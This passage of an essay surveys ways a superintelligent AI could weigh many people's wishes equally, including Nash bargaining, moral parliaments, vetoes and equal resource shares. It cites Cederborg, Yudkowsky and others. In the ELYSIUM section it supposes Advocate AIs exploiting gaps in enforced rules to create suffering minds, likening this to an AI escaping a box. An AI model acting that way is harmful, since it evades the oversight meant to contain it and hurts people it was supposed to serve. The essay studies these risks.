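where *u*ᵢ is the option's utility for party *i* and *p*ᵢ is the party's weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write about moral theories and use their probabilities as weights. With people, equal influence means equal weights, and the AI maximises the Nash product, which is the product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

In the three-person case, let the fallback be each person's worst outcome, which is worth 0. If A gets a share *p*, the gains are *p*, *p* and 1 − *p*, and their product is *p*² − *p*³. The product is largest at *p* = 2/3, where its derivative, 2*p* − 3*p*², is 0. So A gets two thirds and B gets one third, the same split as equal shares of time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that with two parties, two options and this fallback, the formula always gives the same odds as random dictatorship.

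The formula doesn't need a common scale for utilities. If the third person gets only half as much from B, the product halves for every value of *p*, and the best *p* is still 2/3. Equalizing outcomes would double the ratio of B's share to A's. The formula also treats two people with identical wishes the same way as one party with twice the weight, so the result depends on how many people want something.

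The Nash product favours compromise. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. The formula selects the third whenever the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. But it depends only on expected utilities, so if there are just two options, it treats dividing the time between them and tossing a suitably weighted coin once as equivalent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a drawback, since people who want to split a charitable budget between two causes usually like that more than gambling the whole sum on one of them. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that a weighted sum of utilities on a normalised scale was better, but in the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) they call the question open. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty,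 Proportionality and Bargaining*, have since developed another bargaining method, meant to divide resources among options in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

### The choice of fallback

In a real negotiation, the fallback is whatever happens if the parties walk away. The designer of an imaginary parliament has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list three candidates: each party's worst outcome, the random-dictator baseline, and an outcome fixed from outside, such as the AI doing nothing.

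The choice of fallback can matter a great deal. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong thread in which readers tried to make Bostrom's idea precise, contains a test case. Suppose 90 people get a utility of *x* each and 10 people get *y* each, and the AI can bring about any pair for which *x*² + *y*² is at most 1. If the fallback is 0 for everyone, the Nash product is largest when *x* is about 0.95 and *y* about 0.32. Under the random-dictator baseline, the fallback is 0.9 for each of the 90 and 0.1 for each of the 10, and the best pair is about 0.99 and 0.16. (A comment in the thread gives nearly this second pair for a fallback of 0, apparently by mistake.) The random-dictator baseline halves each minority member's utility because each member of the majority can count on 0.9 without a deal.

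### One vote or many

Designers also have to decide how much the delegates settle at once. If the delegates vote on one pair of options at a time, they cannot trade votes, and majority voting can produce cycles, which Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical defect.

Separate votes can also leave everybody worse off. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is split equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours giving the money to extinction prevention. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving the money to homeless people. On a scale from −10 to 10, letting the two die and funding extinction prevention scores 9 on both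 theories. But if Jenny applies the Nash product to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score on both theories is 0.

Bundling the decisions together solves both problems, and does so completely if there is a single vote on everything. But Newberry and Ord admit that such a vote is too complex to give anyone practical guidance. That may be less of an obstacle for an AI that can model many options at once. Bundling still doesn't help someone who faces only one decision, a case the Polymath thread raises. If the slightly more probable of two theories finds option A slightly better than the alternative and the other theory finds it vastly worse, A wins. Participants suggested that delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or that the designer give them something to trade by adding dummy bills they would believe to be real.

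### What hostile delegates can extract

A hostile preference is a wish, held for its own sake, that other people fare badly. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) argues that the random-dictator baseline gives people with such wishes enormous power. He assumes that delegates represent their people perfectly and vote only once, on which AI to build next. Having a single vote avoids the cycles.

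In his thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates intend to vote for the maximum punishment. Everyone believes this vote has some chance of winning, so the heretics' delegates look for a deal. The fanatics would give up their small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, and the heretics dread the maximum so much that they agree. Almost everybody then votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out. The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, provided the AI can think of something far worse.

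Newberry and Ord hoped that delegates would bargain until the lottery contained no votes that anyone strongly wanted to avoid, and that is what happens here. The heretics' delegates are making concessions to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. The AI does whatever gets the most votes, so if they had all voted for one decent plan, it would have won easily.

Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of the problem in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. Suppose 1% of the delegates are hostile, and the others value a good future at +1 and the future the hostile delegates want at −100. Without a deal, the others have a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, so their expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. They would prefer a certain 0, so they would give the hostile delegates every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to harm them.

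In general, if a fraction *f* of the delegates are hostile and the harm is *h* times as bad as the good future is good, everyone else's fallback is 1 − *f*(1 + *h*). With *h* = 1 and 1% hostile, the fallback is 0.98, and the hostile delegates can extract very little. With *h* = 1,000, it is −9.01, and everyone else would accept a guaranteed harm no worse than that. If *h* is a million, one hostile person in a million is about enough to bring the fallback to 0. In small groups, a modest harm can be enough. A reader of Cederborg's post proposed a version in which five people, one of them a sadist, choose between cake and spanking. The fallback there reaches 0 when a spanking is four times as bad as cake is good.

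These figures show how much people would concede if they had to, but what they actually concede depends on the bargaining and on what else the hostile delegates want. The table uses Yudkowsky's values for 99 people and adds one hostile person, who rates harming everyone at 1 and a good future for the others at 0. The random-dictator baseline is therefore worth 0.01 to this person. The table shows how the result varies with the value this person places on owning everything without harming anyone.

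| Value of owning everything harmlessly | Smallest share the hostile person would accept | Share under the Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | about 3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | about 11% |
| 0.02 | 50% | about 51% |
| 0.01 | 100% | about 100% |

Somebody who is only partly hostile can be placated with small concessions, while somebody who cares about almost nothing except other people's suffering gets everything. The procedure therefore rewards hostility and gives everyone a reason to seem more hostile than they are.

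Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't blackmail each other, but such a rule wouldn't help here, because the fanatics would vote for the punishment even if nobody offered them anything. Dai's 2010 discussion included another safeguard, which treats any outcome worse than the random-dictator baseline as no worse than the baseline. Delegates then couldn't gain by threatening anything worse than the baseline, but the baseline already includes the hostile delegates' chance of winning the lottery.

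Yudkowsky accepted the objection and wrote that it was more than sufficient reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Why people are a harder case than theories

The flaw does less damage when the delegates represent one person's moral theories. That person decides which theories get delegates, and probably few people would give even 1% of them to a theory on which the misery of others is good in itself. But among eight billion people, some are bound to be hostile, and an AI that excluded them would no longer be giving everyone the same influence. Also, if the human-welfare delegates lose the argument over Kira's dinner, their theory doesn't suffer, but a person whose delegate accepts a terrible deal has to live with it. Finally, most people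 have little power to harm others on a large scale, whereas a powerful AI might make −100 a realistic figure.

A single person's parliament isn't completely safe, though. As Cederborg notes, the view that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell is common. The same calculation would apply to somebody who gave that view a probability of 1%.

### Changing the rules

The simplest fix is to drop the chance element and tell the delegates that the option with the most votes will win. The hostile 1% then have no bargaining power, since the other 99% can outvote them. But the thirty people who want to end animal farming have none either, and the seventy win on both issues. Cederborg warns that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it wanted to everyone else. The united 51% with a mild wish to harm the rest, for example, could act on it. Even if no such bloc existed at the start,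 any 51 people out of 100 could form one by agreeing to divide everything among themselves.

Another repair keeps the Nash product but changes the fallback. Using each person's worst outcome as the fallback makes the problem worse. With one hostile person among 100, the fallback is −100 for each of the other 99 and 0 for the hostile person. Giving the hostile person all the resources reduces each other person's gain over the fallback only from 101 to 100, and the product is largest when the hostile person gets everything. This holds even if that person values harmless ownership at 0.5, a case where the random-dictator baseline led to a concession of only 3%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same pattern among moral theories. A very improbable theory can completely determine the outcome if the fallback is terrible by its rival's standards and hardly matters by its own.

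If the fallback is that the AI does nothing, hostile people can no longer gain from a chance of ruling everyone else. But they would rather have nothing happen than see other people thrive, so they could refuse every plan that helped the others until somebody gave them something in return for agreeing. Cederborg instead proposes that the parliament ignore hostile wishes about a person unless that person approves of counting them.

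## Individual vetoes

Cederborg's proposal gives each person a veto over hostile wishes that concern them. Designers could also give each person a general veto, so that the AI may do nothing that anybody rejects. Or they could use a proportional veto, which lets 10% of people rule out 10% of the options, whatever those options concern. All three treat people equally, but they only give people influence over what the AI must not do.

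### A veto over everything

If everyone has a general veto, the AI needs unanimous consent. When somebody refuses, the AI has to fall back on a default, usually whatever would have happened anyway. The rule therefore favours the status quo, because a single person can block any change. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a plan, the chance of nobody objecting would be about 0.03%.

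How far a general veto narrows the options depends on the fallback. In the three-person case, where A gets a share *p* of the time, a fallback worth 0 to everyone gives nobody a reason to veto anything, so every mixture remains, from A all of the time to B all of the time. If the fallback is worth 0.3 to each person, the two people who want A veto any *p* below 0.3 and the third vetoes any *p* above 0.7, which leaves everything in between. If the fallback is the present arrangement, and A and B already get half of the time each, any change makes somebody worse off, so nothing can change. The veto therefore either keeps everything as it is or leaves a range of options, and then the AI needs some other rule to choose among them.

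### An AI that may only make Pareto improvements

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, has suggested combining a general veto with a lottery. The AI would compare each option with a world without superintelligence and drop any option that made somebody worse off. If bargaining failed, one randomly drawn person would choose among the remaining options. A fanatic who won the draw couldn't have heretics tortured, because torture would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI. This removes the threat that hostile delegates can use to win concessions in a moral parliament.

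Cederborg objects that two people out of eight billion may be enough to veto every option. In his example, Bob believes that an AI with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that a world whose fate is decided by an unethical AI is worse than a world without one. Dave is a heretic in Bob's eyes and doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than he would have been without it. If it doesn't, Bob is worse off, even if the AI does nothing at all, because he thinks an AI that could punish Dave and doesn't has failed in its duty. Bob's objection needn't be infinitely strong, as long as it outweighs the most that the AI could offer him.

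The two people needn't be hostile. In another of Cederborg's examples, somebody in ancient Egypt pulled down a temple and used the stones to build a newer one, which is now also in ruins. Intef thinks that an AI in charge of the world has a moral duty to rebuild the older temple from those stones, and Ahmose thinks it has a duty to rebuild the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails to do so. Hardly anyone else would mind either way, but the AI can't rebuild both, so at least one of the two would prefer no AI.

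This makes the Pareto standard look much more demanding than it does in economics. An AI that gave everyone a real veto would have to ask whether a change upsets people who want their neighbours to burn in hell. Economists don't usually ask that when they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement.

One reply is that most fanatics would accept compensation. Suppose there are nine heretics and one fanatic, and the AI can make twenty cakes. The fanatic minds each cake that goes to a heretic as much as he enjoys one of his own. The AI can still give each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven, which leaves the fanatic ahead by the equivalent of two cakes. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so many of them would probably accept something like this. But the heretics together can never get more cakes than the fanatic does, and with *k* such fanatics they can get at most 1/(*k* +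 1) of the total. Ninety-nine fanatics would limit everyone else to 1%. Compensation also wouldn't work for Bob, who would refuse any amount of it.

Bob might change his mind on reflection, as supporters of CEV would hope. Cederborg answers that learning more facts need not change what somebody values, and that everyone like Bob would have to change, not just most of them. A clever enough AI might get around the problem, for example by building a successor that cannot punish Dave and so has no duty to. Cederborg thinks Bob would see this as another way of letting Dave off. If one person insists on something that another refuses, even a very intelligent AI has no option that both will accept.

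A more promising reply changes the baseline to what would happen if the AI, having already been built, did nothing. Inaction is then always permitted, and Bob can no longer object to the AI's existence. He would also have to consider that somebody else might build a worse AI. But Cederborg imagines a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. This Bob prefers inaction to any action that leaves Dave unpunished, so inaction may be the AI's only permitted option.

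Nobody knows whether people like this exist or would keep their views on reflection. One reader who debated the matter with Cederborg at first gave a 20% chance that there would be no Pareto improvements. He later accepted the argument about the original baseline, but found the second Bob much less convincing. Still, designers would need to be confident that no such pair exists among billions of people, which seems difficult. An AI that does nothing is not dangerous in itself, but it would not protect people from the next AI.

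### A veto over matters that concern oneself

Cederborg's own rule, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, restricts preferences instead of outcomes. The AI counts a preference about any person only if it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or if that person would approve of the AI counting it. Because the rule doesn't forbid any outcome, two people can both use it and still leave the AI with options. In the moral parliament, the fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for the maximum punishment on the fanatics' behalf, so the heretics' delegates would have no reason to make concessions.

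But it's often unclear whether a preference is about somebody. If the preference has to name the person, a fanatic can avoid the rule by asking for the punishment of "all heretics". If it only has to affect the person when satisfied, almost every preference about a shared world is about somebody, and the personal veto becomes a general one. Steve could then stop the AI from counting his neighbours' wish for a quiet street because he plays the drums. A sensible definition would fall between these two, perhaps covering any wish in which Steve's treatment is part of what the other person wants and not just a side effect. Under that definition, Steve couldn't veto his neighbours' wish, because they would be equally happy if he soundproofed his house.

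Bob's wish is harder to classify because he could say that it concerns the AI's ethics, not Dave. Cederborg uses this point against proposals to delete hostile preferences, but it's also a problem for his own rule unless "about Dave" includes wishes about how an AI must treat Dave. Intef's and Ahmose's wishes aren't about any person, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Those wishes would still paralyse an AI limited to Pareto improvements, but a parliament could outvote Intef or Ahmose.

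The exception for wellbeing could also allow wishes that harm Steve. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. The rule requires either concern for Steve's wellbeing or his approval, not both, so Steve couldn't veto the inquisitor's wish if it counted as concern. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would protect the heretics in his example. That is plausible for endless torture, but less so for milder interference that people often justify as being for somebody's own good.

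Even a well-defined personal veto protects people only from wishes about them. A majority that agrees to divide everything among its members may have no wishes about anyone else, so the veto wouldn't stop it. Cederborg calls this kind of influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that personal control can conflict with unanimous preference. Suppose at least two people each have the final say between some pair of options, and the group never chooses an option if everybody prefers another. Then some sets of preferences rule out every option. Sen's example has two people, whom he calls Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

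| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude gets to decide between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, and would rather not read it, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd gets to decide between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, and would like to read it, which rules out nobody reading it. The only option left is Lewd reading it, but both of them would prefer that Prude read it instead, so that option is ruled out too.

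Cederborg's rule avoids the paradox by discarding some of these preferences. Prude prefers reading the book to letting Lewd read it only because of a wish about Lwed. Without that wish, Prude simply prefers not to read it. Lewd likewise loses the wish that Prude read it but keeps the wish to read it himself. Lewd reading the book now suits both of them, so the AI gives it to Lewd. The drawback is that the AI picks this option even though both people, by their full preferences, would have liked another one better. That may not be a serious drawback, because they agree on the other option only out of a wish to interfere with each other.

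They could also approve of each other's wishes. The AI would then have to reject Lewd reading the book, since both prefer that Prude read it. But it might choose that nobody reads it, which is Lewd's last choice, so Lewd would be wise to approve only as part of a deal. The exception for wellbeing can have the same result without anybody's approval. If Prude sincerely thinks the book would corrupt Lewd, and Lewd sincerely thinks it would do Prude good, both wishes count as concern, and Lewd doesn't get to read the book, although the rule was supposed to protect him from this sort of meddling.

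### A veto in proportion to numbers

A proportional veto doesn't require anyone to decide whose business something is. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that any group should be able to veto a share of the options equal to its share of the population. Formally, a group *T* of the *n* people blocks option *a* if there is a set of options *S* such that every member of *T* prefers everything in *S* to *a*, and

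(share of all options that are in *S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n*,

where |*T*| is the number of people in the group. So 30% of people can block an option if they all prefer the same 70% of the options, and a little more, to it. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group can block.

With a finite list of options, the core always contains at least one. Moulin also showed that no group can have a larger veto than this without a risk that every option is ruled out (explained in Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*). A general veto gives every individual far more than that limit, so Bob and Dave can rule everything out. Under a proportional veto, a hostile 1% can rule out only 1% of the options, so they can't force concessions from everyone else by threatening to block everything.

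People can find an option in the core by taking turns striking out their least favourite of those that remain. The result can depend on who goes first, so this doesn't treat people equally unless the order is random. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives a rule that selects from the core without favouring anybody, and a reasonably fast way to compute the core itself. It also shows that a pessimist, who expects the worst option in the core to win, can quickly work out how to gain by lying.

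In the three-person case, let the options be all the possible values of *p*. The two people who want A are two thirds of the population, so they can block any *p* if more than a third of the options give A more time. That eliminates everything below 2/3. The third person can block any *p* if more than two thirds of the options give A less time, which eliminates everything above 2/3. The proportional veto therefore leaves only *p* = 2/3, the same mixture as under equal shares of time, whereas the general veto with a worthless fallback left every mixture.

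The united 51% does worse than under majority rule, but what happens to the minority depends on the list of options. Suppose 100 people are choosing among 100 plans. The minority of 49 ranks the plans from least to most harmful, and the other 51 people rank them in the opposite order. The 51 can block the 50 least harmful plans, and the 49 can block the 48 most harmful, which leaves the 51st and 52nd least harmful. If 60 of the plans are harmless, the AI has to choose a harmless one. If only 40 are harmless, it has to choose a harmful one, though not one of the worst. A lone person gets very little protection, since one person in eight billion can block only one eight-billionth of the options.

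### Counting what an AI could do

An AI that acts over time has infinitely many possible policies, so Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, measure them by volume instead of counting them. A policy specifies how likely the AI is to take each action in each situation. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These frequencies make the policy a point in a space with one dimension per combination, and all the possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. A group with 30% of the people can then veto 30% of the shape's volume.

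Each person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so a flat cut separates the policies that a person likes least from the rest. In Alamdari and colleagues' procedure, each person in turn cuts off the remaining policies they like least, removing slightly less than 1/*n* of the original volume. The AI then picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward. Drawing on earlier work about machine learning with many participants, Alamdari and colleagues show that if groups need a small margin *ε* beyond their normal share to block a policy, some policy always remains and a computer can find one efficiently. The cuts require no interpersonal comparison, because doubling somebody's rewards doesn't change which policies that person likes least. The final choice does depend on how the AI scales people's rewards, but this hardly matters in the three-person case, because the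 cuts leave almost nothing to choose from. Alamdari and colleagues didn't include the procedure in their experiments.

Volume is a questionable measure of what people care about. An AI could come up with ten harmful variations of any harmless plan. Harmful plans would then make up about 91% of the options, and a minority of 49% couldn't veto them all. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) choose the measure explicitly. They study how a group can pick a statement that expresses its common ground when a language model can write endless candidates, and they weight each candidate by how likely the model is to produce it. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%, even a small minority can veto the insults. Chooi and colleagues add that people would have to find the weights broadly acceptable. This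 condition is serious for a powerful AI, because whoever sets the weights decides how much everyone can veto.

Their procedure draws a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random person and removes that person's least favourite, until one statement is left. It is practical for large populations because the number of draws it needs depends on the margin *ε* and not on the number of people. With a margin of 0.1, for example, 30% of people can block a statement only if they prefer more than 80% of the statements to it. At that margin, their formula gives about 10,800 draws for 95% confidence.

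Chooi and colleagues also tested voting rules on simulated people. A language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. They gave each rule only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements, then measured the smallest margin at which no group among the full 100 could block the winner. On abortion, that margin averaged 0.0008 for a veto-based rule and 0.011 for the Schulze method, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first choices wins, averaged 0.087, worse than the 0.061 for a statement picked at random. A veto-based rule naturally does well on a test based on vetoes, and real people may be less predictable than simulated ones.

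Another test compared a veto-based rule with a language model's guess at a compromise on abortion, using simulated voters who were all conservatives. When the model knew only the topic, its average margin was 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement and the 0.001 for the veto-based rule. Giving the model descriptions of the sampled voters lowered its margin to 0.11. An AI that guesses what a group could accept may therefore do much worse than one that lets people veto what they can't accept.

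An option that survives everyone's vetoes isn't necessarily good. Suppose three people rank four options and approve of only their top two. The first ranks them B, C, D, A, the second C, A, D, B, and the third A, B, D, C. Two people approve of each of A, B and C, and nobody approves of D. But if each person can block their last choice, A, B and C are eliminated and only D is left in the core. Dong and colleagues found a larger case in which almost everyone approved of almost every option, but the only option in the core was one that nobody approved of. They suggest making a minority's power to block an option depend on how many people approve of it, and combining this with a majority threshold. That would exclude D, but it would also weaken the minority's veto over options the majority likes.

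## Equal shares of resources and computing power

Votes, parliaments and vetoes all give people influence over a single decision that applies to everyone. Designers could avoid most such decisions by giving each person an equal share of the AI's resources and computing power, which the AI would use as that person wished.

In the three-person case, equal shares gave A two thirds of the time and B one third, because everyone had to live with the same option. Suppose instead that A is life in a city, B is life in a forest, and there is room for both. Two people can then live in the city and the third in the forest, each with a third of the resources. If a third is enough to provide 95% of what a person could get from the whole, everyone has a utility of 0.95. That is far better for the third person than the 1/2 that equal outcomes gave, and only slightly worse for the other two than majority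 rule. If utility is proportional to resources, everyone has just 1/3, and the two who want the city would much prefer majority rule.

The case for equal shares therefore depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to people. A superintelligent AI might have the whole Milky Way to divide, which has at least 100 billion stars, or about a dozen for each person alive. Many people would struggle to think of anything they wanted that a dozen stars couldn't provide, but a dozen wouldn't be nearly enough for somebody who wanted to fill the universe with temples.

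### What to divide

Designers also have to decide what the shares consist of. Matter and energy are the most general choice, since an AI could turn them into almost anything else, including computers. Computing power suits people who would be happy in a simulated world or who mainly want answers to questions. It does little for someone who wants a real valley, unless someone will sell them one. AI effort, meaning the AI's time and attention, is most useful to people who already own land or factories for it to improve. Income lets people choose among all of these, but what it buys depends on prices, which depend on what everyone else wants.

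Dividing only one resource equally leaves inequalities in the others in place. For example, today's landowners could keep all their land and still receive the same share of computing power as everyone else.

### Dworkin's auction

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose idea of equal resources underlies equality of power, proposed a way to divide many different things at once. He imagined people shipwrecked on an uninhabited island. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money, and an auctioneer sells everything on the island. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change their bids. The result should then pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

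Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have 100 shells each, and the auctioneer has 100 hectares of land and 100 units of computing power to sell. Ana wants only land and Ben wants only computing power, so each spends all their shells on that. Cleo values a hectare as much as a unit of computing power, so she buys whichever is cheaper, which drives the two prices together. With 300 shells for 200 items, each item costs 1.5 shells, and each person can buy about 67 items.

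| | Bundle after the auction | Value to its owner | Value of an identical third of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 67 hectares | 67 | 33 |
| Ben | 67 units of computing power | 67 | 33 |
| Cleo | 33 hectares, 33 units of computing power | 67 | 67 |

Ana would get nothing out of Ben's bundle and half as much out of Cleo's as out of her own. Ben is in the same position, and Cleo finds all three bundles equally good, so nobody envies anybody. Giving everyone an identical third would also pass the envy test, but the auction doubles what Ana and Ben get and leaves Cleo no worse off, so it is a Pareto improvement.

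The auction doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, because the prices depend only on how each person trades one resource off against another. For the same reason, it can leave people with very unequal welfare. Suppose Ben has an illness, and nine tenths of any computing power he gets must go to running his treatment. He still has no use for land, so he makes the same bids, gets the same bundle and doesn't envy anybody else's. But his welfare is now about 7, while Ana and Cleo have 67 each. Even if the AI gave him all the computing power, he would reach only 10. The AI could bring the others down to his level only by leaving most of the land unused.

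Dworkin thought people should pay for their own expensive tastes but not for bad luck such as Ben's. He proposed asking how much insurance people would have bought with their equal budgets if everyone had faced the same risk of the illness. Everyone then pays the premium for that much insurance, and Ben receives the payout. This helps him, but probably less than equal welfare would require, since people rarely spend everything they have on insurance.

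The envy test also covers only what people think of the bundles. Bob, the man in Cederborg's example who believes a powerful AI must punish heretics, may like his own bundle best and still object to how a heretic lives. Equal shares remove a reason to fight over resources, but people still need protection from neighbours who want to hurt them.

### A universe for each person

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single community could be the best one for everybody, so a utopia should be a framework within which people found, join and leave communities, and nobody may impose their own vision on others. To model this, he imagined that each person could create any world they liked, and that its inhabitants could leave for worlds of their own. A world would last only if everyone in it preferred it to the alternatives. Nozick is a forerunner of the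 proposals below because he described communities with borders and a right to leave, but he did not support equal shares, and much of the book argues against redistribution.

In Nozick's model, a world needs inhabitants who are willing to stay. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) removes that requirement by simulating the inhabitants. He regards merging incompatible preferences as the hardest part of aligning an AI with many people, and proposes not to merge them. He assumes that there is already a way to learn what each person wants.

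Each person would receive a simulated universe that a superintelligent AI continually adjusts to what that person would want on reflection. They could enter as a software copy, which is easier to back up and modify, or experience the simulation from their biological body while robots looked after it. Keeping the biological body probably does more to preserve the person's identity. The universe need not be fair or free of pain, and its owner could be a king, a slave or a villain in it. The other characters could be simulations with no inner life. People could visit each other's universes, and two or more could share one by accepting a common set of values, with a "divorce" option if it went wrong.

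Another superintelligence would act as the operating system of the physical world, dividing resources among the universes and keeping the computers safe. So one large collective decision remains, which is how to divide those resources. Yampolskiy gives everyone a universe but doesn't say how big each one should be, and he lists resource allocation among the problems still to solve. Equal computing power would be an obvious rule.

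He claims that the arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want. He acknowledges that such people might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world, but he thinks the physical world would be easier to defend with most people out of it. He also claims that if an AI failed, the damage would stay inside its universe. That seems true of an AI that runs a single universe, but it can't be true of the AI that runs the physical world, because that AI could harm every universe if it failed.

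The proposal also has trouble satisfying people who want something real. For someone who wants to be loved, a simulated spouse with no inner life is a poor substitute for a real one. Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, since knowing it might make them feel that nobody else is real. But people who have forgotten can't easily decide to leave, and some would hate the idea of being deceived for life, even if they would never find out.

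### The ELYSIUM proposal

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024), by Roko, who writes on the forum LessWrong, offers a version with explicit rules. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person gets a personal utopia and an Advocate, an AI that works out what the person would want on reflection and builds the utopia to match. People can pool their resources and live together.

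A few rules apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it". Nobody may use a utopia as a weapon, and an Advocate may create a new mind only if that mind enthusiastically consents to existing. Separate AIs enforce the rules. People still have to agree on the rules, their enforcement and the size of the shares. Roko thinks most human conflict could become a much easier negotiation over who gets how much. A reader of the proposal doubted there would be any negotiation, because an aligned superintelligence could simply impose an equal division of computing power. The reader also expected everyone to choose a simulated utopia, arguing that nobody wants one that has to obey the laws of physics, but Roko was less sure.

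Cederborg's criticism in the comments assumes that the AIs enforce every rule perfectly and that each Advocate represents its person perfectly. In the example, Bob wishes nobody any harm, but he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI would punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate wants to punish him. It can't touch Steve's utopia, so it designs OldSteve, a mind that Steve could have become under certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He suffers horribly, but the causes are all inside his own mind, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself, and the Advocate can make many copies of OldSteve without breaking any of the rules.

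Roko first answered that this would be a problem only if the Advocates had far more optimization power than the AIs policing them. That misses the point of the example, in which the policing AIs enforce the rules perfectly but the rules have a gap. Somebody could write a rule against OldSteve, but Cederborg argues more broadly that people would be writing rules to contain billions of AIs cleverer than themselves, some of which want to hurt somebody. He compares this to locking a clever AI in a box. Even if people close every gap they can find, the AI may find another, so it is safer not to build an AI that wants to get out.

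Roko's other answer is that distance prevents most conflict. Very isolated people need little policing, and hardly anybody pursues a vendetta against a stranger on another continent. This is a fair point about people, who get tired and have other things to do, but it is less reassuring about an Advocate that can search for Steve for as long as it takes to find him.

### Paying to stop other people

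The thread also discusses two ways to give people more protection. In the first, which Roko calls simulated war, anybody can stop a computation in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sets of resources are then destroyed. People who badly wanted to stop something could do so without attacking the whole system. Both sides would have a strong reason to negotiate first, since both would otherwise lose resources.

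Cederborg replied that ten people with modest needs could use this rule to kill nine others. The ten would use nine of their ten equal shares to destroy everything the nine have, then live on the remaining share. The rule is even more dangerous for a lone individual, because a thousand people who disliked that person's way of life could end it by giving up a thousandth of a share each. In another of Cederborg's examples, a 55% majority uses 45 of its 55 percentage points of the resources to destroy everyone else's, and the remaining 10 to hurt them.

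Roko answered that a majority so determined to do harm would stop anybody from building ELYSIUM. But, as with the united 51%, a wish too mild to act on today may be enough once there is a powerful AI, because the majority can then act on it using only resources they don't need. Roko would also ban threats, much as the law bans protection rackets. But Cederborg's attackers mean their threats. They would like the victim to give in, but they would rather hurt someone who refuses than leave that person alone, so if they can't make threats they will attack. Simulated war would remove the main attraction of an equal share, which is that other people can't vote it away.

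The other suggestion is a "cosmic block", which would prevent some or all other utopias from knowing that a person exists, except through a few agreed tests such as whether torture is happening. Roko would even remove Steve from the Advocate's model of the world. Cederborg objected that this would require deleting everyone's memories of Steve and of conversations about him. People would lose much of their past, which would make it harder to work out what they would want on reflection. Bob's Advocate would still want to punish heretics, and it could look for clues in its negotiations with other Advocates or in Steve's influence on people who knew him.

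Roko concedes part of this. Even if Bob's Advocate knew nothing about Steve, it could invent a similar person and mistreat them in a way that passed the tests. He expects a milder form of the problem to be common, because many people would want a utopia full of others who look up to them. The inhabitants might agree to this and still have worse lives than they could have elsewhere. He suggests requiring informed consent and checking how much of each life is miserable. He also points to Scott Alexander's essay on an imaginary archipelago of communities, where a central government teaches every child about the other communities and how to leave. He admits he has no fully satisfactory answer.

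Cederborg instead proposes a personal veto over hostile wishes, which would stop an Advocate from wanting to hurt Steve at all. Roko thinks an AI's wishes would give people more to fight about than separate places that each belong to one person.

Equal shares protect people better than a moral parliament with a random-dictator baseline because, without simulated war, a heretic keeps his share whatever the fanatics want. But even one eight-billionth of what a superintelligence controls could hold an enormous number of suffering minds. OldSteve, the clearest victim in Cederborg's example, has no share to protect him.

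### Equal allotments of AI

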